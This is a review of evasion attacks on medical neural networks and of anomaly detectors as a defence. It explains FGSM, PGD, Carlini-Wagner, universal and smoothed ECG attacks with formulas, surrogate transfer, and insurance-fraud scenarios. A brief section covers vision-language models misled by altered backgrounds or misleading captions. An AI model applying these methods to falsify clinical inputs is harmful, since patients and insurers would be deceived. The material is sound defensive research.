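# Evasion attacks on clinical prediction networks, and anomaly detectors as a defence

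## How an evasion attack works and what an anomaly detector is meant to do

A clinical prediction network is a neural network that turns measurements of a patient into a diagnosis or a forecast. Some of these networks take images. For example, a network can grade diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) from a photograph of the retina. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) covers this task, along with detecting lung disease on chest X-rays and melanoma on photographs of the skin. Other networks take vital signs and laboratory values over time. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) covers networks that forecast blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, and death or sepsis in hospital patients. An app can turn a glucose forecast into a suggested insulin dose, which the patient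 approves and a pump delivers. Both kinds of network receive their input as a list of numbers and compute an answer from it using weights set during training.

In an evasion attack, someone alters that list at the time of use so that the network makes a wrong prediction. The network under attack is called the victim model, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. An input that nobody has tampered with is called benign, even if the patient is very sick. One proposed defence is an anomaly detector, a separate model that scores how far each input departs from normal data and flags the input if its score is above a threshold.

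An evasion attack alters a network's inputs after training and does not affect the training itself. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, assumes that the attacker can modify only test data. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, so the network is already faulty when training ends. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, makes the same distinction, and NIST, the US standards agency, lists evasion and poisoning as separate types of attack.

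Evasion attacks differ from plain forgery. Someone who pastes a tumour into a CT scan changes what the scan shows, and the picture would mislead a radiologist as readily as a network. An evasion attack on an image changes the network's answer but leaves the visible content alone. The distinction is less clear with vital signs. An attacker who replaces a glucose reading of 110 with 150 has forged a reading, but the change counts as an evasion attack because the attacker chose the number for its effect on the forecast and kept it within the range a living body could produce.

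### Why small changes add up

It seems odd that changes too small to notice could overturn a diagnosis. A linear risk score makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose a hospital predicts deterioration from 100 measurements. It standardises each one (subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation), so that a value of 1 is an ordinary amount of variation between patients. The score $s$ is a weighted sum in which every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the logistic function turns it into a risk:

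$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i x_i, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A patient with a score of −0.5 has a predicted risk of 38%. Suppose an attacker raises every measurement with a positive weight by 0.1 standard deviations and lowers every measurement with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the score, so a hundred of them add 1.0. This raises the score to +0.5 and the predicted risk to 62%. If systolic blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg across patients, the attacker changes it by only 2 mmHg, which a clinician would be unlikely to question.

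Random errors of the same size barely change the prediction. If each change is equally likely to go up or down, most of them cancel, and the total comes to about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, which puts the predicted risk near 35% or 40%. So a model can cope well with noisy equipment and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no bigger than the noise.

The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If there are $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, an attacker who can change each input by up to $\varepsilon$ can move the score by up to $\varepsilon m n$. This grows with the number of inputs, even if $\varepsilon$ stays the same. In an image with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01, the scores of benign patients spread out exactly as much as before if the inputs vary independently. But a change of 0.1 per pixel can now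 move the score by 10, and a change of 0.01 can move it by 1.

For a linear model the attack is exact, and Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers build them from almost linear parts to make them easy to train.

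That last step is in dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output bends between an input and its adversarial example. If the linear account were strictly right, both would lie on one linear piece of the function. They did not, and the output bent more often in the attack direction than in a random one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measured the raw score of the attacker's chosen class along the same kind of path and found it close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results are compatible, since a line can have many small kinks and still run roughly straight. The linear account is probably better treated as an approximation that explains why crude attacks work so well than as a full theory of why adversarial examples exist.

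### Computing the change

In a deep network, the attacker has to compute the harmful direction because it cannot be read directly from the weights. Training uses the gradient of a loss function, $L$, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, to adjust each pixel or reading so that the loss rises. For a diagnosis, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* that the same method works for other tasks if the attacker uses a different loss. For a glucose forecast, that could be the forecast error.

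Attackers also have a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, which limits how much they can change the input. Most of the medical work measures this by the largest change to any single value (the $L_\infty$ distance). Other options are the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs ($L_2$) and the number of values changed ($L_0$).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. It looks only at whether the gradient for each value is positive or negative, and moves that value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

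$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $y$ the correct answer. On the linear risk score, this reproduces the attack in the worked example. On one large image network, a budget equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the class the network assigned to a photograph.

One big step can overshoot, because the harmful direction changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a value drifts outside the budget, the method pulls it back to the edge:

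$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls the input back inside the budget. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, which they supported with experiments but did not prove. Taking more steps did make the attack stronger than FGSM, which takes only one. A network they had hardened on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD with the same budget.

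The Carlini–Wagner attack asks a different question. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and do as much damage as they can within it, whereas Carlini and Wagner fix the wrong answer they want and look for the smallest change that produces it. In their $L_2$ version the attacker chooses a target class $t$ and minimises a sum of two terms, the size of the change $\delta$ and a penalty for as long as the network's answer is still something else:

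$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before conversion into probabilities. Suppose a skin network gives "melanoma" a raw score of 3.5 and "harmless mole" 2.0, and the attacker wants it to answer "harmless mole". The penalty starts at 1.5 and reaches zero when the two scores tie. The constant $\kappa$ lets the attacker require the wrong class to lead by a set margin, which makes the wrong answer confident. The constant $c$ balances the penalty against the size of the change. If $c$ is too small, the attack seldom succeeds, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so the attacker searches for the smallest $c$ that works. In their comparison of variants, Carlini and Wagner allowed 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps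 each, whereas FGSM needs only one gradient.

With this extra effort, the new attacks succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Earlier attacks had succeeded against it 0.5% of the time. A defence that stops FGSM may therefore have stopped only a weak attack, and the same caution applies to results on detectors. Results labelled "Carlini–Wagner" also do not always refer to the same attack. Ma and colleagues use the name for PGD with the penalty above in place of the usual loss, inside a fixed $L_\infty$ budget.

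### What the attacker has to know

All three methods require the gradient, so the attacker needs the victim model's weights. An attack with that access is called a white-box attack. Biggio and colleagues called this perfect knowledge and contrasted it with limited knowledge, in which the attacker knows the kind of classifier and what its inputs look like, but has neither the trained model nor its training data.

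In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. One method is to send the model many slightly different inputs and estimate the gradient from its outputs. Another is to search through a set of permitted edits without using gradients. Elnawawy and colleagues use URET, a toolkit that searches this way and is designed to produce altered records that still make sense as records.

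The attacker can instead train a stand-in model, called a surrogate, on similar data, run a white-box attack on it, and send the result to the real target. This is a transferred attack. Biggio and colleagues recommend labelling the surrogate's training data with the target's outputs where the attacker can get them, so that the surrogate copies the target, including its mistakes. Transfer works because models that learn the same task end up with similar weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and found that a simple classifier often misclassified the same ones. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

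Transferred attacks are usually weaker than attacks that use the target network's own gradients. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 64.2% accuracy on PGD examples made with a separately trained copy, and 50.0% on examples made with seven steps of PGD using its own gradients.

An attacker needs access to the model's input as well as a method for altering it. For glucose monitors, Elnawawy and colleagues assume the attacker can write to the path between sensor and phone, for example through a Bluetooth exploit or malware. An attacker who intercepts data this way has a limitation that most papers ignore. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) observe in *When Not to Classify* that someone who intercepts a scan does not know the correct diagnosis. An interceptor who has the victim model can guarantee that its answer changes, but if the original answer was wrong, the change may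 correct it.

### What the detector does with an input

An anomaly detector stands between the data source and the victim model. In outline it works like this:

1. Its builders collect benign data and fit a model of what normal inputs look like. The model may be as simple as a store of past examples with a measure of distance.
2. When a new input arrives, the detector gives it an anomaly score, for instance its distance from the nearest stored examples.
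3. The detector compares the score with a threshold. One way to set the threshold is to take benign data kept out of training and choose the value that only 5% of them exceed.
4. An input below the threshold goes on to the victim model. An input above it waits for review or a repeat measurement.

In the glucose system that Elnawawy and colleagues describe, the patient may check the flagged reading and the sensor may measure again. For X-ray and MRI, Miller and colleagues propose making no diagnosis from a flagged image and taking a new scan. But a patient in a hurry may accept a false reading that looks plausible, and a repeat scan takes time.

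Hospital monitors already sound alarms when a single vital sign crosses a limit. Anomaly detectors analyze many signals together over time, so they can flag a heart rate that is unremarkable on its own but unusual given that patient's blood pressure. Some use the victim model's internal features. Others are also trained on attacked samples, a practice called outlier exposure. The detectors that rely most on attacked samples are ordinary two-class classifiers that learn to separate attacked from benign inputs, which is how Dong and colleagues define adversarial detection. The more a detector depends on examples of known attacks, the less its results indicate how well it would detect unknown ones.

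Using an anomaly detector as a defence relies on the assumption that attacked inputs look unusual and benign ones do not. Miller and colleagues hypothesise that a machine may be able to detect a change that no human can see. The detector can still miss an attacked input that looks normal, or flag a benign input from a very sick patient because it looks unusual.

The mathematics of the attack doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. If the 100 standardised measurements in the earlier example vary independently, and the detector scores each patient by squared distance from the average patient, benign patients score about 100, give or take 14. The attack that moved the risk from 38% to 62% adds about 1 to the score, so this detector would be nearly useless against it.

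An anomaly detector might catch these attacks because real measurements are strongly correlated. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and glucose changes gradually from one reading to the next. A pattern of small ups and downs that follows the victim model's gradient is likely to break such regularities, and a detector that has learned them could notice. But an attacker who can read the patient's other measurements can try to preserve the correlations, and Elnawawy and colleagues include this possibility in their threat model. Biggio and colleagues had already gone further by adding a term to their attack that moves the altered input towards regions where legitimate data are dense. Such an attacker can try to fool the detector as well as the victim model.

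### The alternative of hardening the network

Adversarial training is the best-known competing defence, and it changes the victim model itself. During training, the builders attack the network at every step and make it learn the correct answer for the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

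The inner part of adversarial training finds the worst change within the budget, usually with PGD, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the damage. If the training works, the network answers correctly despite the attack, which may go unnoticed. A detector instead withholds the input and raises an alarm.

The medical papers disagree on whether adversarial training harms performance on benign data. Dong and colleagues write that it generally preserves that performance, while Elnawawy and colleagues write that it often reduces it, which is one of their reasons for preferring a detector. Early experiments also gave mixed results. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error on untouched digits fell slightly too. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues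 scored 87.3% on untouched images, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs, which are harder to classify than digits and closer to clinical images. A detector does not change the victim model's answers on the inputs it lets through.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 inputs, of which an attacker has altered 100.

| | Flagged | Passed on | Total |
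|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The other 20 reach the victim model and may affect the patient's treatment. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that were attacked, 80 out of 125, or 64%. When precision is low, nurses who respond to the alarms make many unnecessary checks, and Elnawawy and colleagues cite evidence that false alarms are associated with slower responses to later real ones.

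Of the three measures, only precision depends on how common attacks are. If 10 inputs were attacked instead of 100, the same detector would flag 8 of them and the same 45 benign inputs, and its precision would drop to 15%.

All three figures are for a single threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random attacked input above a random benign one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. If the detector in the table gave only two scores, "flag" and "pass", and ties counted as half, its AUC would be 87.5%. A high AUC does not determine where to set the threshold or how many false alarms a ward would face.

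If the 100 independent measurements follow a normal distribution, the squared-distance detector has an AUC of about 52%. A detector built with knowledge of the attack's exact direction would reach 76%, the highest AUC possible for any detector that uses only those measurements.

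## Attacks on image classifiers for the retina, the chest and the skin

Most early experiments on evasion attacks used handwritten digits and everyday photographs. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, were among the first to try the same methods on clinical images. They used public data to train one network to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist, a second to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and a third to detect melanoma on magnified photographs of the skin. They started each from ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs), and trained it further on medical images. Most medical classifiers of the time were built this way, and the three networks performed roughly as well as the published systems they imitated.

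The main attack was PGD with 20 steps and a budget of ε = 0.02. That is about 5 of 255 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and half as much if they run from −1 to 1. For the black-box version, the researchers trained a second ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They also tried a visible patch, pasted onto the image like a sticker. Accuracy on the test images was as follows:

| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
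|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| White-box PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box PGD | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| White-box patch | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box patch | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Under white-box PGD, the networks misclassified every image, with an average confidence of 100%. Under black-box PGD, average confidence was still 91% to 93%, about the same as on untouched images. A hospital that sends only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore have caught few of these attacks.

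Accuracy fell to 0%, which is worse than guessing, because the researchers pushed every image towards the wrong answer. To do that, they had to know the right answer. A doctor who alters a picture of their own patient may well know it, unlike the interceptor that Miller and colleagues describe. But a dishonest surgeon who wants every mole to count as melanoma would leave the true melanomas alone. The 0% accuracy therefore reflects how much control the attacker had over the network, and a realistic fraud would produce fewer errors.

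The patch works differently from PGD because one patch has to work on any image. During its training, the researchers pasted it onto many images at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its pixels to raise the probability of the class they wanted:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, X, L, T))\big]$$

Here $A$ pastes patch $p$ onto image $X$ at location $L$ with rotation and scaling $T$, and $\hat{y}$ is the target class. As a control, the researchers pasted a patch made from the real image that the network had assigned to the target class most confidently.

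Accuracy understates the harm done by this control. For a diagnostic network, AUC is the chance that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. On chest X-rays, the natural patch left accuracy at 92.1% but cut AUC from 93.7% to 53.9%, which is close to guessing. Both figures are possible only if most test images belonged to one class, so that a network could reach high accuracy by giving the same answer nearly every time. On skin images, AUC fell to 48.2%. The learned patches were far stronger, cutting AUC to 0.4% or less on every task, but the crude natural patch was still enough to disrupt two of the three networks.

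### Is medicine unusually exposed?

Finlayson and colleagues argued that it is, and their most obvious argument is financial. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already "upcode", or choose the diagnosis codes that pay most. If insurers required a network to confirm diagnoses before they paid, a dishonest provider could alter an image until the network gave the desired result. One scenario in the paper is based on a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An imitator could add noise to borderline photographs so that the insurer's network always approved surgery. In other scenarios, a drug company makes tumours in a clinical trial appear to shrink, or an insurer hides mild retinopathy to avoid paying for operations.

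All of these attacks were hypothetical. The incentives are evidence that people would like to cheat, but not that they would choose this method, since upcoding requires neither a neural network nor gradients. Swapping in a photograph of someone else's melanoma would also be easier. Finlayson and colleagues answer this last point well. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs identify patients almost as fingerprints do, so an insurer could check for swapped images, whereas an adversarial example still matches the patient. This kind of fraud becomes more plausible as insurers and regulators leave more decisions to networks.

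Another argument is that specialists disagree about the correct diagnosis for many scans, so an attacker who alters only borderline ones gives a human reviewer little reason to object. This is plausible, but the experiment attacked all the test images and did not look at borderline cases separately. Disagreement among doctors also makes attacks harder to measure. In 2023, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues pointed out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* that one physician may regard an X-ray as adversarial while another considers it legitimate. They also argued that errors should not all count equally, because confusing two diseases does less harm when both have the same treatment.

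Medical images are also highly standardised. Technicians take them in fixed positions with fixed exposure, so an attack does not have to survive changes of light and angle, as it would on a road sign. Standardisation helps the defender too. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that it could make specialised defences easier to build, and anomalies are easier to detect when normal images resemble each other.

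The evidence that hospitals update software slowly is indirect. In 2013, most US hospitals still coded diseases with a dictionary from 1978, although a revision had existed since 1990. But switching to the new codes could cost a major health centre up to $20 million, and replacing the weights of one network may be much simpler.

There is better evidence that hospital systems are insecure. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images freely accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers. Being able to read a scan does not necessarily let an outsider change it, though. *Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues, 2021) cites a more relevant case, in which security researchers used a Raspberry Pi, a cheap pocket-sized computer, to break into a hospital's image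 system. They could intercept scans and install malware between the sender and the receiver.

The last argument, and the only one that has been tested directly, is that developers reuse the same few pretrained architectures, so an attacker can easily build a surrogate that resembles the target model.

### What the surrogate has to share with the victim

Bortsova and colleagues noticed that earlier black-box studies of medical networks, including the one by Finlayson and colleagues, had trained the surrogate on the same data as the victim. An outside attacker would often have to use other data and might also guess the architecture wrong, so Bortsova and colleagues varied the data and the architecture one at a time.

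The networks detected diabetic retinopathy, 14 findings on chest X-rays, and breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They used one of two common architectures, Inception-v3 or Densenet-121, and the attacker could not query the network under attack. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 of 255 grey levels. When the pixel changes were shuffled into random positions, they lowered AUC by at most one percentage point at this limit, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes, not their size.

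The table shows the victim's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD, when both networks were trained on the same data. "Scratch" means training began from random weights.

| Victim | Surrogate | Architecture | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | No attack | – | 94% | 78% | 87% |
| Pretrained | Pretrained | Same | 0% | 31% | 61% |
| Pretrained | Pretrained | Different | 24% | 50% | 75% |
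| Pretrained | Scratch | Same | 80% | 55% | 71% |
| Scratch | No attack | – | 86% | 75% | 87% |
| Scratch | Scratch | Same | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| Scratch | Scratch | Different | 55% | 64% | 71% |

When the surrogate and the target shared pretraining and architecture, the attack on the retinal network was as complete as a white-box attack. When the surrogate was trained from random weights instead, the same target kept an AUC of 80%. The effect was weaker for chest X-rays and reversed for lymph nodes, where attacks transferred better between two networks trained from scratch than between two pretrained ones. Pretraining had improved accuracy most on the retina and not at all on the lymph nodes. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks which benefit from ImageNet keep more of what they learned there, and so have similar weaknesses.

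The attack was also weaker when the surrogate and victim were trained on different data. With both networks trained from scratch on separate halves of the data, using the same architecture, the victim's AUC under attack rose from 44% to 56% on retinal images and from 41% to 67% on lymph node images. Halving the surrogate's training data raised the retinal AUC further, to 75%. All of these images came from the same collection, and an attacker with images from a different hospital might have even less success.

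Finlayson and colleagues gave their black-box attacker the same architecture, pretraining and data as the target network, so their result of 0.01% accuracy on retinal images is best read as what a very well-informed outsider could achieve. Bortsova and colleagues concluded that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without access to them, because the changes to the images became visible before they had most of their effect. Ma and colleagues found medical networks easier to attack than networks for everyday photographs, but they used white-box attacks, so the two conclusions are compatible.

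Bortsova and colleagues recommend that hospitals avoid pretrained networks only if doing so does not reduce accuracy much, and one of their experiments shows why. They trained retinal networks on only about 3,900 images and attacked them using surrogate networks trained on separate data. The attack reduced the pretrained network's AUC from 88% to 13%. The AUC of the network trained from scratch hardly changed, but it was only 61% before the attack, which is too low to be of much use in a clinic. They also advise developers to keep the architecture and training data private while publishing how they evaluated the system. This secrecy does not protect against an insider who has the model.

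Results on one dataset may not hold on another. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers. Each study used only one chest X-ray dataset, nine tested a single architecture, and only five considered an attacker without full access. When Ghamizi and colleagues tested seven models on three datasets, vulnerability varied a lot, and some models resisted the attacks.

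### One change for every patient

PGD computes a new change for each image, so the attacker needs to have the image and time to work on it. A universal perturbation avoids both requirements because it is a single pattern of small changes that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every image.

Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, tried this on COVID-Net, a pair of open-source networks that sort chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. Their method starts with an empty pattern $\rho$ and goes through the training images in random order. If the current pattern already changes the network's answer on an image, the method moves on. Otherwise it computes an FGSM step for that image, and if the step changes the answer, adds it to the pattern and trims the total back to the size limit $\xi$:

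$$\rho \leftarrow \Pi_{\xi}\Big(\rho + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\rho,\ C(x))\big)\Big)$$

$C(x)$ is the network's original answer. The researchers set the limit at 2% of the size of an average image, which allows a change of about 5 grey levels per pixel. The finished pattern fooled the two networks on 85.7% to 87.4% of test images, compared with 13.4% to 22.1% for random patterns of the same size.

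The network classified nearly every attacked image as COVID-19. Only 31 of the 231 test images showed COVID-19, so a network that always gives this answer is wrong on 200 of them, or 86.6%. The headline figure therefore reflects many false alarms and few missed infections. The researchers suspect that the training data contributed, since only 152 of its 13,569 images showed COVID-19 and the training gave these extra weight.

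An attacker who wanted to hide infections could instead design a pattern that makes a network assign images to a chosen class. At the 2% limit, such patterns moved at least 93.9% of test images into the chosen class, including almost all the COVID-19 images. At the 1% limit, the smaller network still classified nearly all the COVID-19 images correctly.

These were white-box attacks, and universal patterns transferred poorly between architectures. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested seven architectures on skin lesions, retinal scans and pneumonia. Patterns made for an Inception-v3 network fooled that network on 92%, 70% and 82% of images. The same patterns fooled networks of other architectures on about 45%, 2% and 10%. So an attacker who wants to use one pattern for all patients has to know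 which architecture the victim uses.

The same group also retrained the networks on images that carried universal patterns, then attacked them again with new patterns. For COVID-Net, five rounds of retraining cut the fooling rate from about 87% to 22%, though the smaller network still misclassified 45% of the other pneumonia cases. In the 2021 study, the rate fell from 70% to 13% on retinal scans but only from 92% to 82% on skin lesions. For pneumonia it fell from 82% to 47%, mainly because the attacked network now called most images normal, which hardly helps patients with pneumonia.

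### What a clinician would notice

These attacks assume that the network's answer decides what happens next. Mangaokar and colleagues object that radiologists still look at medical images, so if an attacker makes a network report disease on a healthy X-ray, the radiologist will see that the X-ray looks healthy and the attack will fail. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point. The radiologist only has to notice that the diagnosis does not fit the image, which is possible without spotting the noise.

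This objection is strong where a clinician reads every image independently. It is weaker for borderline cases, where either diagnosis looks reasonable, and it does not apply when nobody reads the image. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a device that checks for diabetic eye disease, the first to make a diagnosis from an image without a clinician's input. An insurer that screens thousands of claims by machine would be in a similar position.

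Attackers can also change what the clinician sees, which is closer to forgery than to an evasion attack. Mangaokar and colleagues built a tool that redraws a patient's X-ray or retinal photograph with signs of a disease while keeping the features that identify the patient. The medical professionals in their study could not tell the fakes from real images.

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger test with mammograms. They trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. The alterations changed a diagnostic network's answer in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. After the generator removed cancers that the network had detected, the network classified 42 of 44 cases as cancer-free. These answers were in a sense correct for the altered images, which no longer showed the cancer, but they were wrong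 for the patients.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 mammograms, half of them fake, was real. They identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The best of them had seven years' experience and wrongly rejected only 6% of the real images. Another identified 51% of the fakes but wrongly rejected 35% of the real images. The researchers then showed the radiologists 100 pairs of real and fake images side by side and tested them again on new images. Two improved, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced went from identifying 44% of the fakes to 27%. One of the two who improved also became worse at recognising real mammograms. This simple form of training is therefore not a dependable defence.

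Neither experiment shows whether clinicians would notice the small noise of an ordinary evasion attack, and researchers who judged this by eye on X-rays reached different conclusions. Bortsova and colleagues could see subtle changes at about 2.5 grey levels, while Hirano and colleagues, in 2021, described changes of up to 10 grey levels as almost imperceptible. The patterns differed in shape, which may explain part of the disagreement. Bortsova and colleagues called for a blinded study with medical experts.

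### Vision-language models

The results above date from 2018 to 2023 and concern networks that choose from a short list of diagnoses. Many newer medical systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. These models are much larger and were trained on far more varied data, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not suggest that this protects them.

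Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, tested models that answer questions about eight kinds of medical image. Models with ordinary fine-tuning answered 95% of questions correctly on untouched images and about 25% under PGD. The researchers then trained a version with adversarial training and reinforcement learning. In use, this version also applied randomised smoothing, which combines the answers to many randomly noised copies of an image and can guarantee a stable answer against changes below a certain size. It kept 84.45% accuracy under the same attack. That is a large improvement, but the team that built the defence reported the figure, and a model hardened against one kind of attack may do less well against another.

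Outsiders do not have the gradients of commercial models, so Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, designed a black-box attack that transfers between models. It changes the background of the image to draw the model's attention away from the diseased area. Across six kinds of medical image, they report that a range of vision-language models gave wrong but clinically plausible diagnoses. A plausible wrong answer is harder for a busy clinician to dismiss than an absurd one, so human review offers less protection. Researchers also continue to publish new attacks on chest X-rays, as in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026).

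An attacker may not have to alter the image to mislead a model that also reads text. In *Aloe-Vision* (2026), a study of open medical models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost much of its accuracy under adversarial conditions, especially when a misleading caption came with the image. Open models trained specifically to resist misleading cues did better than their standard versions, even in medical specialties and on image types that the training had not covered. A detector that examines only the image would miss a misleading caption, because the image is unaltered.

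## Attacks on ECGs and hospital records

A change of a few grey levels is hard to see on a scan because every pixel uses the same scale and nobody reads pixels one at a time. Laboratory results have different units, and clinicians read each result individually. A rise of 2 mmHg in systolic blood pressure means very little, but a rise of 2 mmol/L in potassium, from 4 to 6, is an emergency. Researchers usually rescale the measurements before they attack a record so that a single limit on the size of the change can apply to all of them, but the altered record may still make no medical sense.

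A large change can also look normal. If an attacker raises a heart rate from 70 to 85 beats per minute, a nurse who sees only the second number has no reason to doubt it. So an attack on a record needs to be plausible, which is different from being invisible. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies from many fields, groups the rules for plausibility into three kinds. Some rules limit which entries an attacker can change, some specify the form of a valid entry, and some describe how entries depend on each other. Only 33 of the 53 studies considered which entries an attacker could change.

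An ECG, the trace of the heart's voltage over time, falls between an image and a table. Its values all share one unit, but clinicians read it as a curve, so they notice the shape of a change more than its size.

### Smooth changes to an ECG

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. Nature Medicine published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. The 13-layer network had won a public competition in 2017. It sorts recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. The competition data were 8,528 single-lead recordings, the kind a smartwatch makes, each lasting between 9 seconds and about a minute. The researchers trained the network on 90% of the recordings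 and tested it on the remaining 850 or so, where it was 88% accurate.

Ordinary PGD leaves visible marks on an ECG. Each iteration moves every voltage up or down by the same amount, so neighbouring voltages often end up at opposite edges of the budget, and the trace shows small square steps that no heart would produce. Smoothing the finished attack would remove these steps but also much of the attack, because a change that alternates between the top and bottom of the budget averages out to almost zero.

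Han and colleagues therefore put the smoothing inside the attack:

$$x' = x + \frac{K_1 * \theta + K_2 * \theta + \dots + K_5 * \theta}{5}$$

Here $x$ is the original recording, $x'$ the altered one and $\theta$ the raw change. $K_1$ to $K_5$ are bell-shaped sets of weights that cover between 5 and 19 neighbouring voltages. The symbol $*$ means that each point of $\theta$ becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. PGD adjusts $\theta$ using the loss on the smoothed result, so it finds changes that still work after smoothing.

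The attack changed the diagnosis for roughly 550 test recordings, or 74% of those the network had originally classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, the researchers aimed for a "normal" diagnosis, since a missed case may go untreated. For the other classes, any wrong diagnosis counted as a success.

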